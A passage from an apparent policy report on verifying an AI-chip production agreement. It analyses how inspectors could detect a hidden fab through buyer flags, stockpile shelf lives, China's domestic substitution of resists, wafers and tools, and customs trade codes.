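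Diversion of EUV inputs is easier to hide in Taiwan or South Korea, where declared fabs buy them every month. SEMI forecasts that world capacity at 7 nm and below will pass 1 million wafers a month in 2026 (SemiMedia, 2025). The reference fab's capacity would be about 1% of that. A diversion within a large declared EUV fab could therefore look like ordinary growth or waste.

Most of this advanced capacity does not make AI chips. At the reference fab's die size and yield, the 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would have needed about 635,000 wafers. The world's fabs at 7 nm and below could start 850,000 wafers a month in 2024. Even with two such dies in every chip, the AI chips would have used only about six weeks of that capacity. Phone processors account for much of the rest.

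An unexplained delivery of EUV resist would point to an undeclared advanced process, but not to AI chips in particular. If the agreement covered every advanced fab, inspectors could open an investigation without first identifying which chips were being made.

### How often a warning would be right

Suppose inspectors use a flag, a rule that marks a buyer for further checks when its purchases look unusual. The flag catches 80% of real diversions and wrongly marks 5% of honest buyers. One buyer in 500 is cheating. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a marked buyer is a cheat:

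P(cheating | marked) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here s is the share of cheats that the flag catches, f is the share of honest buyers that it marks, and p is the share of all buyers who cheat. The result is 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0499), or about 3%. Counting 5,000 buyers shows why it is so low:

| | Cheats | Honest buyers | Chance that a buyer in this group is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 10 | 4,990 | 0.2% |
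| Marked by one flag | 8 | About 250 | 3% |
| Marked by two independent flags | 6.4 | About 12.5 | 34% |

A second flag of the same quality would remove most of the honest buyers. But inspectors who acted only when both flags were raised would miss 36% of the cheats, compared with 20% for one flag.

A rate of one cheat in 500 is plausible. SEMI tracks 424 fabs and production lines for 300 mm wafers worldwide, including pilot and research sites. If inspectors ran the flag on all of them every month, they would get about 21 false alarms a month even if nobody cheated. They could send that many written questions, but probably couldn't make that many site visits.

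Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the remaining diversions. If the flag caught every diversion but also marked 5% of honest buyers, fewer than 4% of the buyers it marked would be diverting. If it caught only 80% of diversions but marked 0.5% of honest buyers, that share would rise to 24%.

Other intelligence would also make the flag more useful by narrowing the search. ESWIN's prospectus forecasts that mainland China will have more than 70 working 300 mm fabs by the end of 2026. If a reliable tip showed that one of 70 fabs was diverting materials, a fab with a single flag would have about a 19% chance of being the one, and a fab with two independent flags would have about a 79% chance.

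The figures for two flags depend on their errors being independent, but an honest fab that expands buys more wafers, resist and laser gas together. Suppose that half of the honest buyers marked by the wafer flag also trigger the resist flag, while the resist flag still catches 80% of the cheats. Among the 5,000 buyers, the two flags together would mark 6.4 cheats and about 125 honest buyers. Only about 5% of the marked buyers would be cheats, barely better than with one flag.

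Inspectors could reduce this problem by comparing purchases with declared wafer starts instead of last year's orders. An honest expansion would then raise both purchases and wafer starts. A new process could still increase several inputs per wafer at once, so combining flags that have different innocent explanations would help. For example, a process change might explain extra resist orders, but it would not explain purchases of focus rings for a tool the fab had scrapped.

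## How long stockpiles could run a hidden plant

A state that expects an agreement to come into force could buy a hidden fab's inputs in advance, so inspectors need to know how long a stockpile could keep the plant running.

A fab needs all its inputs at once, so it stops when the first of them runs out or spoils. For each input:

running time = the smaller of (stock ÷ monthly use) and (remaining shelf life)

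A hidden plant can run only as long as its shortest-lasting stockpile. Suppose a state has a three-year supply of wafers, a two-year supply of neon and a one-year supply of EUV resist that will spoil in six months. The plant can run for six months unless it gets fresh resist.

A smaller plant uses up its stock more slowly, but its resist spoils just as fast. In six months, the reference fab would make about 1.9 million good dies, and a plant a tenth its size would make about 190,000.

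Those figures assume that the plant was already running, with wafers at every stage of the process. A plant that starts empty would produce less, because each wafer needs new coats of resist during most of its time in the plant. If a wafer needs these coats over a period of three months, the plant could not finish wafers that it started after the third month, and the reference fab would make only about 950,000 good dies. That would still be far more than enough for a cheat that needed 100,000.

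### What spoils, and how fast

Resist is the most perishable of the main inputs. The older grades usually keep for about a year. MicroChemicals' *Overview of the possible critical shelf lifes for photoresists* (2021) lists a shelf life of 12 months from production for most AZ-brand resists and six or nine months for a few. Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy* lists 13 months for most of the company's own resists.

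Shelf-life estimates for advanced resists are shorter and less consistent. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) cites a newspaper's figure of three to six months for high-end resists. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times says resists typically last six to 12 months. Both conclude that large stockpiles are impractical. The figures may differ partly because some count from production and others from delivery. MicroChemicals guarantees customers only three months of remaining life because some resists come in large batches made months apart. Grenville, of Inpria, reported in 2013 that an early metal-oxide resist lasted more than three months at room temperature.

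According to MicroChemicals' *Storage and Handling of Photoresists and Ancillaries*, the light-sensitive compound in the older resist grades slowly breaks down, and in some diluted resists it also forms particles. Exposed areas then dissolve more slowly in the developer, while areas that should stay begin to dissolve. The pattern loses contrast, and narrow gaps become hard to open. Filtering out the particles doesn't restore the resist, because it also removes the light-sensitive compound. In chemically amplified resists, even a little acid released by the photoacid generator (PAG) in the bottle can start cutting the protective groups off the polymer before the resist reaches a wafer.

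Resist ages gradually before and after its expiry date, which marks the end of the maker's guarantee. MicroChemicals notes that a demanding process may need a different light dose or development time before that date, while a less demanding one may work well long after it. In the reference fab, old resist would probably fail first on the 15 EUV layers, and the operator might be able to use expired resist for much longer on the coarsest layers.

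Retesting can show that an old batch still works, and Kayaku offers shelf-life extensions for eligible products, but retesting doesn't slow ageing the way cold storage does. Shin-Etsu MicroSi's *CEM Temperature and Shelf life Requirements* (2004) covers coatings that fabs put on top of resist to sharpen the image. Most of them lasted two to four times as long in a refrigerator as at room temperature. A state probably couldn't gain that much with advanced resists, because their normal shelf lives are already based on cold storage. JSR Micro's *Material Safety Data Sheet* (2009), for example, specifies storage at 0–10 °C for an ArF resist.

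A state might instead store the ingredients separately. Solvent makes up 80–95% of the JSR resist, and MicroChemicals warns that dilution speeds up ageing, so undiluted ingredients may well keep longer. They would also take up little space, since a year's EUV resist for the reference fab contains only about 36 kg of solids. Making good resist from them would be much harder. Murashige writes that even specialist makers struggle to keep quality consistent over time, partly because the polymer and PAG don't spread evenly through the liquid. The state would need a small resist factory and people who knew the formula, and would have to hide both. Inspectors should therefore ask about stocks of PAGs and resist polymers as well as finished resist.

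Most other inputs last longer. Kayaku lists a shelf life of either 13 or 24 months for its developers. Water-based developer weakens as carbon dioxide seeps through the container walls and neutralises the alkali. Pure neon doesn't age, although the fluorine in ready-mixed laser gas can slowly react with the cylinder. Some precursors are stable in sealed containers, but others gradually decompose. Focus rings and other silicon or ceramic parts should keep for years in clean packaging, while rubber seals age sooner.

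Mask blanks pre-coated with resist can spoil in storage. *Photomask blank shelf-life study on e-beam chemically amplified resists* (Qian, Chan and colleagues, 2002) examined how packaging and storage conditions affect blanks coated with these resists, which are much more sensitive to their surroundings than older ones. Finished masks carry no resist, so a state that had its masks written before the agreement would avoid this problem.

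Wafers have no formal expiry date, but the supplier Wafer World recommends using them within 18 months, before their surfaces deteriorate. UniversityWafer's *Are Test Grade Silicon Wafers Good for My Research?* explains that the oxide on an old wafer thickens until it is visible as haze, and that sellers may then class the wafer as test grade. Fabs can strip this oxide with acid, so 18 months is not a firm limit. Wafer makers can also slow the change in storage by oxidising polished wafers and treating them with organosilicon compounds, as described in a patent on USPTO.report.

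### One year's stock for the reference fab

Suppose a state buys a year's supply of everything for the reference fab the day before an agreement begins. The table is for the process with 75 patterned layers and leaves out test wafers and waste. Its figures are based on 50 ml of developer per layer, 25 kg of nitrogen trifluoride per cylinder and 50 kg of tungsten hexafluoride per cylinder.

| Input | One year's supply | Usable life | Running time |
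|---|---|---|---|
| EUV resist | 1,800 litres, about 480 one-gallon bottles | 3–12 months | 3–12 months |
| Other resists | 7,200 litres, about 1,900 bottles | 3–13 months, depending on grade | 3–12 months |
| Developer | 450,000 litres | 13–24 months | 12 months |
| Wafers | 120,000, in 4,800 boxes of 25 | At least 18 months | 12 months |
| Neon, without recycling | About 30–110 bottles of 6,000 litres | Years | 12 months |
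| Nitrogen trifluoride | 120 tonnes, 4,800 cylinders | Years | 12 months |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | 0.5–8 tonnes, about 11–160 cylinders | Years, if dry | 12 months |
| Focus rings | 600–860 | Years | 12 months |
| Masks | 90, including spares | Years | More than 12 months |

Resist would almost certainly be the first stock to fail, probably the EUV grade. If its shelf life were six months, half of a year's supply would expire before the plant could use it. Most of the other stocks could last for years if the state bought more. A five-year supply of wafers would fill 24,000 boxes and cost about $58 million at the average 2025 price.

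Recycling also stretches a stock. At a 90% recycling rate, the plant could run ten times as long on the same bottles of neon.

Helium doesn't spoil, but it is hard to store. Suppliers ship it over long distances as a liquid, which slowly boils away even in insulated containers. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking* cites a consultant's estimate that chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply. Elsner cites a figure of 500,000 cubic metres a year for one fab, which would fill about 50,000 ordinary cylinders as compressed gas. The reference fab is small and would probably need far fewer, but helium could still run out before the resist spoiled.

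The rule is least reliable for spare parts that fail unpredictably. A plant might have a hundred spare focus rings and still stop because one component in a lithography machine broke. The toolmaker would normally send an engineer with a replacement, but a hidden plant could not ask for this help without revealing itself.

### What chipmakers normally hold

In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of resist and other materials to South Korea. The Korea Times' *Samsung, SK hynix rush to find new suppliers* (2019) quoted an estimate that Korean chipmakers had about two months of stock. Samsung then bought up to ten months' worth of one resist from a company in Belgium, according to reports described by DHL. SamMobile's *Samsung secures 6 months’ worth of photoresist amid trade restrictions* (2019) estimated that Japanese export approvals would cover Samsung's EUV production for eight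 to nine months.

These reports cast some doubt on the claim that high-end resist lasts only three to six months, because Samsung is unlikely to have wanted ten months' supply at once if half of it would spoil. But the reports aren't conclusive, since Samsung may have taken delivery in stages.

Chipmakers disclosed more about their stocks in March 2026, when war in the Middle East disrupted helium production in Qatar. TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) reported that TSMC had more than two months of helium and that Samsung and SK hynix had about six months. Firstpost gave the two Korean companies four to six months. TechInsights' *Strait of Hormuz* says most fabs carry less than three months' supply. The consultant's six weeks may cover only gas stored at the fab, while the companies may also count gas that suppliers hold for them. The Star's *Middle East tensions rattle chip supply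 chains, raise gas risks* (2026) reports an industry warning that chipmakers can't stockpile such materials without limit.

The memory maker Winbond usually keeps one to two quarters' worth of critical gases and materials, according to TrendForce. Stocks of two to six months therefore seem normal, at least for large chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea.

A declared fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month and keeps two months' supply would have 200,000 wafers in store, enough to run a hidden plant the size of the reference fab for 20 months. If all Chinese fabs held two months' supply, they would have about 6 million 300 mm wafers, enough to run the same plant for 50 years. A state with a large chip industry might therefore need no special stockpile of common inputs, because it could divert a small part of its declared fabs' stocks to the hidden plant.

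Pan's *Chinese chip firms stockpile equipment* reported in 2023 that some of China's largest chip firms were stockpiling tools, spare parts and related materials in response to news that Japan and the Netherlands would help enforce American export restrictions. Tools and most parts are well suited to stockpiling, but resist is not. TrendForce's 2025 article repeats a report that a pause in deliveries from Shin-Etsu in 2021 cut SMIC's efficiency by about 20%. If so, SMIC did not have enough usable resist to get through even a short interruption.

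### Why a build-up looks like prudence

An honest chipmaker had several reasons to buy ahead in 2026. Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) says some of the wafer maker's customers were increasing their stocks because they worried about supply. TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026) describes reports that Japanese resist makers were warning Samsung and SK hynix about disruptions to their raw materials. A purchasing manager who received such a warning would try to order more.

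Large stocks can also result from poor sales. According to Alpha Spread's *Sumco Corp*, customers still held so many wafers in late 2025, especially for mature processors, that SUMCO expected no meaningful recovery in demand until at least 2027.

A state could easily build up a stock of wafers while it negotiated an agreement. Buying five years' supply for the reference fab over two years would take an extra 25,000 wafers a month, less than 1% of what China's fabs use.

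A build-up of resist would be harder to explain. If a resist lasts six months, a fab that buys a year's supply must expect to throw half of it away, share it with another plant or make far more chips than it has announced. The fab would have to buy the resist shortly before the agreement began, because resist bought two years earlier would be useless. But inspectors would have no right to see orders until the agreement took effect, so they would have to find the build-up afterwards in suppliers' records.

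### Counting stocks on the first day

Without an opening inventory, a state could explain almost any later discrepancy by saying that it had used old stock. The agreement should therefore require every fab, supplier and warehouse to declare what it holds on the first day, and inspectors should count as much of it as they can. The harder task is to find stocks that nobody has declared. Inspectors could estimate what a fab ought to have:

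expected opening stock = past purchases − past use − resales and waste

Suppose suppliers' records show that a fab bought 13,000 litres of EUV resist in the year before the agreement and had none in store when that year began. Its wafer records suggest that it used or wasted 12,000 litres and resold none, so it should have 1,000 left. If it declares only 100, the missing 900 litres could supply the reference fab for six months. But if inspectors know past use only to within 5%, their estimate of what should be left could be off by 600 litres, enough for four months. They would notice the loss of 900 litres but could easily miss a smaller one.

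Inspectors would need suppliers' sales records going back about as long as each input lasts. A year or so would be enough for resist. Wafers, masks and parts would require many years of records, and some suppliers may have thrown theirs away. States could reduce this problem by ordering suppliers to preserve sales records as soon as negotiations begin, but that would not help much if a supplier was inside the cheating state and willing to falsify them.

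A small gap in the count matters more when a country has a large stockpile. If China had 6 million wafers in store and inspectors missed 2% of them, the uncounted 120,000 would run the reference fab for a year. Careful counting at declared sites would not help if those wafers were in a warehouse the inspectors didn't know about.

The agreement could also limit the size of each fab's stockpile. With a limit of three months' supply, a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month could still keep 300,000 and divert some of them. The main benefit would be that a large undeclared store would itself be a violation, so inspectors who found 120,000 wafers in a warehouse would not have to prove what they were for.

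Chipmakers would have good reason to object to a three-month limit on stockpiles. In the 2026 helium shortage, it would have roughly halved the reserves that Samsung and SK hynix reportedly had. A compromise would let fabs keep larger reserves in sealed stores, which they could open only after notifying the inspectors.

Resist expires, so a hidden stock would last only about a year. The plant would then need fresh resist from a foreign supplier, a declared fab or a domestic producer, and inspectors could look for that delivery. Inspectors would be most likely to miss a hidden plant in the first year, when the reference fab could make up to 3.8 million good dies from materials bought before the agreement began.

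## Substitution and China's domestic suppliers

A hidden plant that used up its stock of imported resist, or of any other imported input, would have to order more from abroad unless a domestic company could supply it. Even a dominant foreign supplier's sales can reveal the plant only while the plant has to import. Localisation, the replacement of imported inputs with domestic ones, gradually removes that signature. China is attempting it for the whole chip supply chain, as Sugimoto (2026) describes in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai.

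A country can still be importing most of an input when a hidden plant stops needing imports. The state can send the plant domestic supplies and leave the imports to declared fabs. This works once:

domestic suppliers' share of national demand ≥ the hidden plant's share of national demand

The reference fab would account for about 0.3% of China's demand for 300 mm wafers, and domestic makers already meet about half of national demand. It would account for about 0.7% of demand for KrF resist. Chinese companies supply perhaps 3% of that resist, which would be enough for four reference fabs if the quality were good enough. A version of the plant without EUV would need a few percent of national demand for ArF immersion resist, but Chinese companies supply less than 1%.

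### From the laboratory to volume supply

A company that announces a domestic substitute may only have made a laboratory sample. A fab still has to qualify the product by testing it in its own process and approving it for particular steps. For a resist, engineers print test patterns, then run wafers through the whole line to see whether the chips work. Approval for one layer at one fab doesn't carry over to other layers or fabs. Even a qualified supplier may struggle to deliver large quantities of consistent quality.

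Tang (2026), in *Dinglong Starts Mass Production at China’s First Full-Process IC Photoresist Plant*, reported in March that a new plant owned by Dinglong, a materials company in Wuhan, could make 300 tonnes of KrF and ArF resist a year. By mid-2026, Dinglong said it had developed more than 40 such resists, of which nearly 30 had entered customer testing and eight had won batch orders. The 300 tonnes is therefore the plant's capacity, which it would reach only if customers approved and ordered enough of its products.

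Chinese suppliers can take a long time to bring resists to market. Shanghai Sinyang, a Chinese materials company, has been developing them since about 2016, with government subsidies of 11 million yuan in 2025 alone. Sugimoto reports that it has sold only some KrF resist so far and still earns most of its money from other chemicals. Leading chipmakers have approved some KrF and ArF products from Xuzhou B&C, a resist maker backed by a Huawei-linked investment fund. But the company expects to need up to five years to mass-produce its main materials for advanced chips, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026).

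A hidden plant might not wait for a material to qualify, because companies qualify materials mainly to protect their yield. If a poor resist cut the reference fab's yield from 50% to 5%, the fab would still make about 380,000 good dies a year. A hidden plant could also adapt its process to the resist. The Chinese broker Founder Securities reports in a July 2026 research note that China's main processor and memory makers are already adapting their processes to domestic resists. Such changes have limits, because a resist that can't print the finest patterns at all would produce no working chips.

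### What China can supply

**Wafers** are the clearest case of a material that Chinese suppliers can provide in volume. ESWIN produces a million a month, and the reference fab would need only 1% of that. DIGITIMES's *China's Xi'an Eswin tops 1 million monthly 12-inch wafer sales and output* (2026) reports that the company aims to raise its monthly capacity to 1.8 million.

The Chinese government wants domestic companies to supply more than 70% of the wafers that Chinese chipmakers use in 2026, and people in the industry expect it to meet that target, according to Nikkei Asia's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026* (2026). SMIC has asked its customers to accept chips made on domestic wafers, which helps wafer makers qualify their products. Some advanced chips still need foreign wafers. A hidden plant making AI chips might need them too, although a state willing to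 accept a low yield could try domestic ones.

The domestic share of China's supply of **resists** varies greatly by grade. Founder Securities cites estimates from China's electronic materials industry association that domestic companies supply 20–25% of g-line and i-line resist, about 3% of KrF resist and less than 1% of ArF resist. Tang gives similar figures, with a range of 3–5% for KrF. Chinese EUV resist is still in research and development.

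China makes its own tungsten hexafluoride and exports nitrogen trifluoride, so a hidden plant would have little trouble getting gases. The main exception is dichlorosilane, which most Chinese buyers still get from Japan.

There is less information on masks. SMIC makes masks itself, so a plant without EUV could probably get its masks inside China, although the mask shop might need imported blanks. EUV masks would be much harder to source domestically because the blanks and the multi-beam writers come from abroad.

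Chinese companies have made progress with some parts and consumables. The research firm Frost & Sullivan puts Dinglong's share of China's polishing-pad market at 38.5% in 2025. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, says that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines are domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But if one of the remaining components is a lens or laser that only a foreign company can make, SMEE can't finish a machine without it, and a cheat that buys from SMEE still depends on that foreign company.

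Chinese chipmaking tools also vary in how close they are to volume production. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) cites a report that Naura was mass-producing etch tools for 28 nm chips, while SMIC was testing 14 nm tools from Chinese toolmaker AMEC. SMEE's immersion lithography machine for 28 nm chips was still in testing. By November, DIGITIMES was reporting that SMEE's equipment was moving into volume production, but that doesn't show that it can print 7 nm chips reliably.

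*China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC, a flash memory maker, also still depends on foreign tools for its advanced products.

At 60 immersion exposures per wafer, the reference fab without EUV would need about seven immersion machines. If SMEE could not supply them, the state would have to use foreign ones. It might not need to import more, since Chinese companies bought 90 from ASML in 2024 alone.

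| Input | Most advanced stage in China | Would the reference fab need imports? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mm wafers | Volume supply | Possibly, for good yields |
| i-line resist | Volume supply | No |
| KrF resist | Small but growing supply | Probably not |
| ArF immersion resist | Some products qualified | Probably, for the finest layers |
| EUV resist | Laboratory | Yes |
| Most process gases | Volume supply | No |
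| Ultrapure dichlorosilane | Limited supply | Probably, for good yields |
| DUV masks | Production by chipmakers | Possibly blanks |
| EUV masks | No known volume supply | Yes |
| Polishing pads | Volume supply | No |
| Etch tools | Volume supply at 28 nm, testing at 14 nm | Probably, for the hardest steps |
| Immersion lithography machines | Early production at 28 nm | Yes, unless it used machines already in China |

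A plant could also buy every fab input from domestic suppliers and still depend on imports for packaging. Large processors usually sit on a base containing thin layers of an insulating film called ABF. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film*, reports that one Japanese company dominates the film's supply. Inspectors could watch for orders of it, although makers of ordinary processors use it too.

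### Why localisation rates conflict

Published figures for Chinese tools in 2025 range from 21% to 35%, largely because they measure different things.

| Chinese share in 2025 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 35% | Number of tools installed in fabs in China |
| 23% | Spending on new tools by Chinese companies |
| 21% | Spending on tools for making chips, excluding packaging and testing |
| 37% | Spending on etch tools |
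| 30% | Spending on cleaning tools |

Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, gives the highest overall figure, 35%, up from about 25% a year earlier. Li and Gao, in *China lifts semiconductor equipment localization to 35%*, note that this beat the government's target of 30%. The 23% comes from the Chinese research firm JW Insights, cited by 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. The last three rows are the research firm MIR's estimates, which the Chinese chip-news outlet 芯智讯 took from a Nikkei report in June 2026.

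A share by number exceeds a share by value when domestic products are cheaper:

share by value = np / (np + 1 − n)

Here n is the domestic share by number, and p is the average domestic price divided by the average foreign price. If Chinese tools are 35% of new tools by number and 23% of spending, p is about 0.55. This ratio is plausible because Chinese companies sell few lithography machines, which are the most expensive tools.

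However, this source describes the 35% as a share of all tools in fabs, including old ones, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Suppose tools delivered in 2025 made up a fifth of the total at the end of the year. To raise the overall share from 25% to 35%, about 75% of the new tools would have to be Chinese. To account for only 23% of spending, those tools would have to cost a tenth as much as foreign ones on average. The 35% probably counts only tools installed during 2025, or uses a different sample of fabs.

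Price also matters for wafers, because Chinese wafers sell in China for half to two-thirds of the usual world price, according to a company cited by Silverado. If Chinese makers supplied half of the wafers, as Bernstein estimates for 2025, they would receive 33–40% of the money spent on wafers. Between 2022 and 2025, the revenue of nine Chinese wafer makers rose by 37%, while ESWIN's sales volume rose by 244%. Inspectors who tracked revenue would have badly underestimated how many wafers China could make.

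An average across all grades of resist can hide dependence on foreign suppliers for the advanced grades. China set a target of 40% self-sufficiency in resist for 2026. The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi’s Taiwan remarks* (2026) cites a TrendForce estimate that actual self-sufficiency was below 5%. Even if China reached 40%, most of the increase might come from i-line resist, and a hidden fab would still need foreign EUV resist.

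Capacity figures can be even more misleading. If the average Chinese wafer has 30 DUV layers and each coat uses 1 ml, China uses roughly 1,080 tonnes of DUV resist a year. Dinglong's plant and the 500 tonnes of capacity Hengkun is adding could meet about three-quarters of that. Yet Chinese companies now supply at most 5% of the KrF resist and less than 1% of the ArF resist sold in China.

Nata, another Chinese resist maker, can make 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year, seven times what the reference fab without EUV would need for its immersion exposures. Ma (2026), in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*, an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports that Nata's ArF resist brought in just over 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, in 2024. At a guessed price of $500 a litre, that would be about 3 tonnes, and even at half that price it would be only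 about 6 tonnes.

A company may also count the same capacity towards more than one market. ESWIN said that a capacity of 1.2 million wafers a month would let it meet 40% of Chinese demand. But it also supplies Micron and TSMC, and the wafers it sells them may leave China.

Companies that want investors or subsidies have reason to exaggerate their progress, so inspectors should compare their claims with foreign suppliers' sales. Sales to China by Japan's five largest toolmakers fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, and sales by the three that make wafer-processing tools fell by about 20%. China's total spending on tools barely changed in 2025, so the Japanese companies probably lost business to competitors. Some of those competitors were foreign, though. According to 芯智讯, China accounted for 34% of Lam's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up eight percentage points in a year.

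This check would work less well after an agreement began. A state that planned to cheat might understate what its domestic suppliers could do, so that inspectors would keep looking for imports it no longer needed.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

The chip industry had an unplanned test of substitution in July 2019, when Japan tightened controls on exports of three materials to South Korea: photoresist, mainly the EUV grade; hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch and clean wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, a clear film for folding screens. Exporters needed a separate licence for each contract, which could take about 90 days. Japan did not ban the exports, and it approved a first shipment of resist in August.

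| Material | First response | Later substitutes | What stayed Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Stocks and existing Korean suppliers | Soulbrain expanded production of the liquid; SK Materials began mass-producing the gas in 2020 | A much smaller share of supply |
| EUV resist | Stocks and purchases from Belgium | DuPont invested in Korean production; Dongjin's resist reached Samsung's production lines in 2022 | Most of the supply |
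| Fluorinated polyimide | Stocks and continued imports | Korean film makers; thin glass in Samsung's folding phones from 2020 | Some of the supply |

Japan's recorded exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August 2019, but Korean fabs kept running on stocks and other supplies. An inspector who relied on the export records might have wrongly concluded that the fabs were about to stop etching. Soulbrain already made hydrogen fluoride for chipmakers, so it had to expand and improve a product its customers knew. Within about a year, Korean companies had replaced much of what Japan used to supply.

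Resist took longer to replace because no Korean company had an EUV grade ready for production. Samsung's emergency purchases from Belgium probably came from a JSR joint venture, in which case Samsung still depended on a Japanese company. Japanese records of exports to South Korea would not have shown these purchases, but JSR's company-wide sales records could have. The first Korean substitute took about three years to reach production, and Japanese companies still dominate the EUV grade worldwide.

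Polyimide is weaker evidence because Samsung had other reasons to prefer glass, such as its better scratch resistance, and the controls may have had little to do with the change. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, but the new Korean suppliers remained.

Unlike China, South Korea could buy freely from American and European companies and already had EUV machines, at Samsung, for testing new resists. A country facing restrictions from several suppliers at once would probably take longer to find substitutes. But He Hui of the research firm Omdia, quoted by BCCCI, draws a parallel with 2019 and argues that if Japan stopped selling resist to China, Chinese makers would develop faster and China could buy from South Korea or elsewhere.

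If she is right, an agreement that restricts ordinary sales of an input may destroy the signature it relies on. Fabs that can still buy foreign resist have less reason to spend years qualifying a domestic alternative. Monitoring sales without blocking them would probably keep foreign suppliers' records useful for longer. But it would not stop localisation in a country like China, whose government wants domestic suppliers regardless.

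### Whether monitoring can follow the inputs

Localisation can make input monitoring harder. When a hidden fab buys its wafers from a company in the same country, no foreign supplier sees the order and nothing crosses a border. The state can also order both companies to keep quiet, and close ties between suppliers and chipmakers make secrecy easier. Huawei's investment arm put 300 million yuan into Xuzhou B&C in 2021, and TrendForce cites a Nikkei report that Huawei sends engineers to help Naura and SiCarrier develop tools. A hidden fab could work with such suppliers for years without outsiders learning anything about its process.

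The opposing view is that inspections could extend to domestic suppliers as Chinese fabs switch to them. An agreement could require makers of wafers, resists and tools to declare their plants, open their sales records and accept inspections. This seems practical for wafers, because a few large companies make most of China's 300 mm wafers and their factories are hard to hide. Inspectors could count finished wafers and compare them with deliveries to declared fabs.

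Inspectors would have to be very thorough. If they could account for only 99% of ESWIN's million wafers a month, the missing 10,000 could supply the whole reference fab. At a resist plant making 300 tonnes a year, a 1% uncertainty would be 3 tonnes. Inspectors could notice the diversion of the reference fab's annual supply of DUV resist, about 7 tonnes, but would miss the 0.7 tonnes that a fab a tenth the size needs.

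Inspectors could also track what domestic suppliers import. Wafer makers need chip-grade polysilicon, and two companies outside China supply about three-quarters of it worldwide. A Chinese wafer maker that bought far more than its declared output required would have to explain the difference. But Silverado reports that Chinese wafer makers already get a larger share of their polysilicon from China than their foreign rivals do, and China is adding capacity.

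Resist ingredients may disappear from trade records even sooner. Dinglong's plant makes its own polymers, photoacid generators and quenchers. Xuzhou B&C makes everything from basic ingredients to finished resist, and it has supplied Japan's JSR since 2012. Analysts would therefore learn little about either company's output from foreign sales of specialised ingredients.

Tool components look more promising. As with the generators in etch tools, foreign sales of one essential component would show roughly how many lithography machines SMEE could build. But a small stock bought in advance would be enough for the reference fab's seven machines.

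As Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones, the remaining imports can also become more revealing. China now buys foreign wafers for both mature and advanced chips. If domestic companies took over nearly all of the mature market, as one industry executive told Nikkei Asia they could, foreign wafers would go mainly to advanced fabs. If domestic companies supplied 70% of China's wafers, the government's target, China would import about 900,000 of the 3 million it uses each month. The reference fab's 10,000 would still be only about 1% of those imports, but an unfamiliar buyer would find it harder to claim to be making car chips.

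Import monitoring alone is already inadequate for Chinese plants that rely on domestic wafers, KrF resist and common gases. Inspecting domestic suppliers could recover some of the lost information, but only if the state grants access and the suppliers keep honest records. A company outside the state's control can confirm the sale of an imported wafer, but for domestic wafers inspectors have to check both the buyer's and the seller's records against physical evidence, such as crystal furnaces, stocks and tool logs.

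The state could also build an undeclared supplier. This would be difficult for wafers, which take specialised equipment to make, but a plant that only had to make 7 tonnes of resist a year could be small. Inspectors who audited Dinglong and its competitors would find nothing missing from the companies' accounts. They might have to look for chemists who had left those companies, or for the lithography machine the hidden supplier used to test its resist.

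## What customs and trade statistics can show

Trade statistics include any legally imported supplies that a hidden fab uses, but not domestic sales. Most governments publish them monthly, so inspectors could use them without anyone's permission. In a country with a large chip industry, the statistics can track the industry as a whole but are too coarse to reveal a plant the size of the reference fab.

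### From a customs form to a trade code

When goods cross a border, the importer files a declaration with a product code, weight, value and partner country, and the exporter files a similar one in the country of departure. Customs agencies publish totals from these declarations for each code and country. The declarations contain more detail than the totals. A Chinese declaration for silicon wafers also includes their purpose, ingredients, diameter and degree of processing, according to the logistics company JCtrans.

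The codes come from the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. The first six digits mean the same everywhere, and countries can add more. The table uses the 2022 edition, which is in force until the end of 2027.

| HS code | Chip inputs it covers | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 3818.00 | Doped wafers | Solar wafers, wafers of other semiconductors |
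| 3707.10 and 3707.90 | Photoresist, some developers | Printer toner, darkroom chemicals |
| 2804.29 | Neon, helium, krypton, xenon | Helium for scanners and balloons |
| 2812.90 | Nitrogen trifluoride | Sulphur hexafluoride for electrical equipment |
| 2826.19 | Tungsten hexafluoride | Many industrial fluorides |
| 2903 | Fluorocarbons for etching | Refrigerants, solvents |
| 8486.20 | Machines for making chips | Machines for LEDs and other semiconductor devices |
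| 8486.90 | Parts for those machines | Parts for display and wafer-making machines |

National codes can be narrower. China had separate codes for wafers up to 15.24 cm across and for larger ones. *China Tariff Adjustments (2026) and Compliance Risks* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) reports that in January 2026 China also divided each of these at a thickness of 220 micrometres. A 300 mm chip wafer is about 775 micrometres thick and most solar wafers are much thinner, so the code for large, thick wafers should contain mainly chip wafers. But pv magazine's *China to abolish solar export tax rebates in April* (2026) reports that China's official list of solar products includes large wafers both thicker and thinner than 220 micrometres. Silverado also found that some trade under the new codes still seems unrelated to chips.

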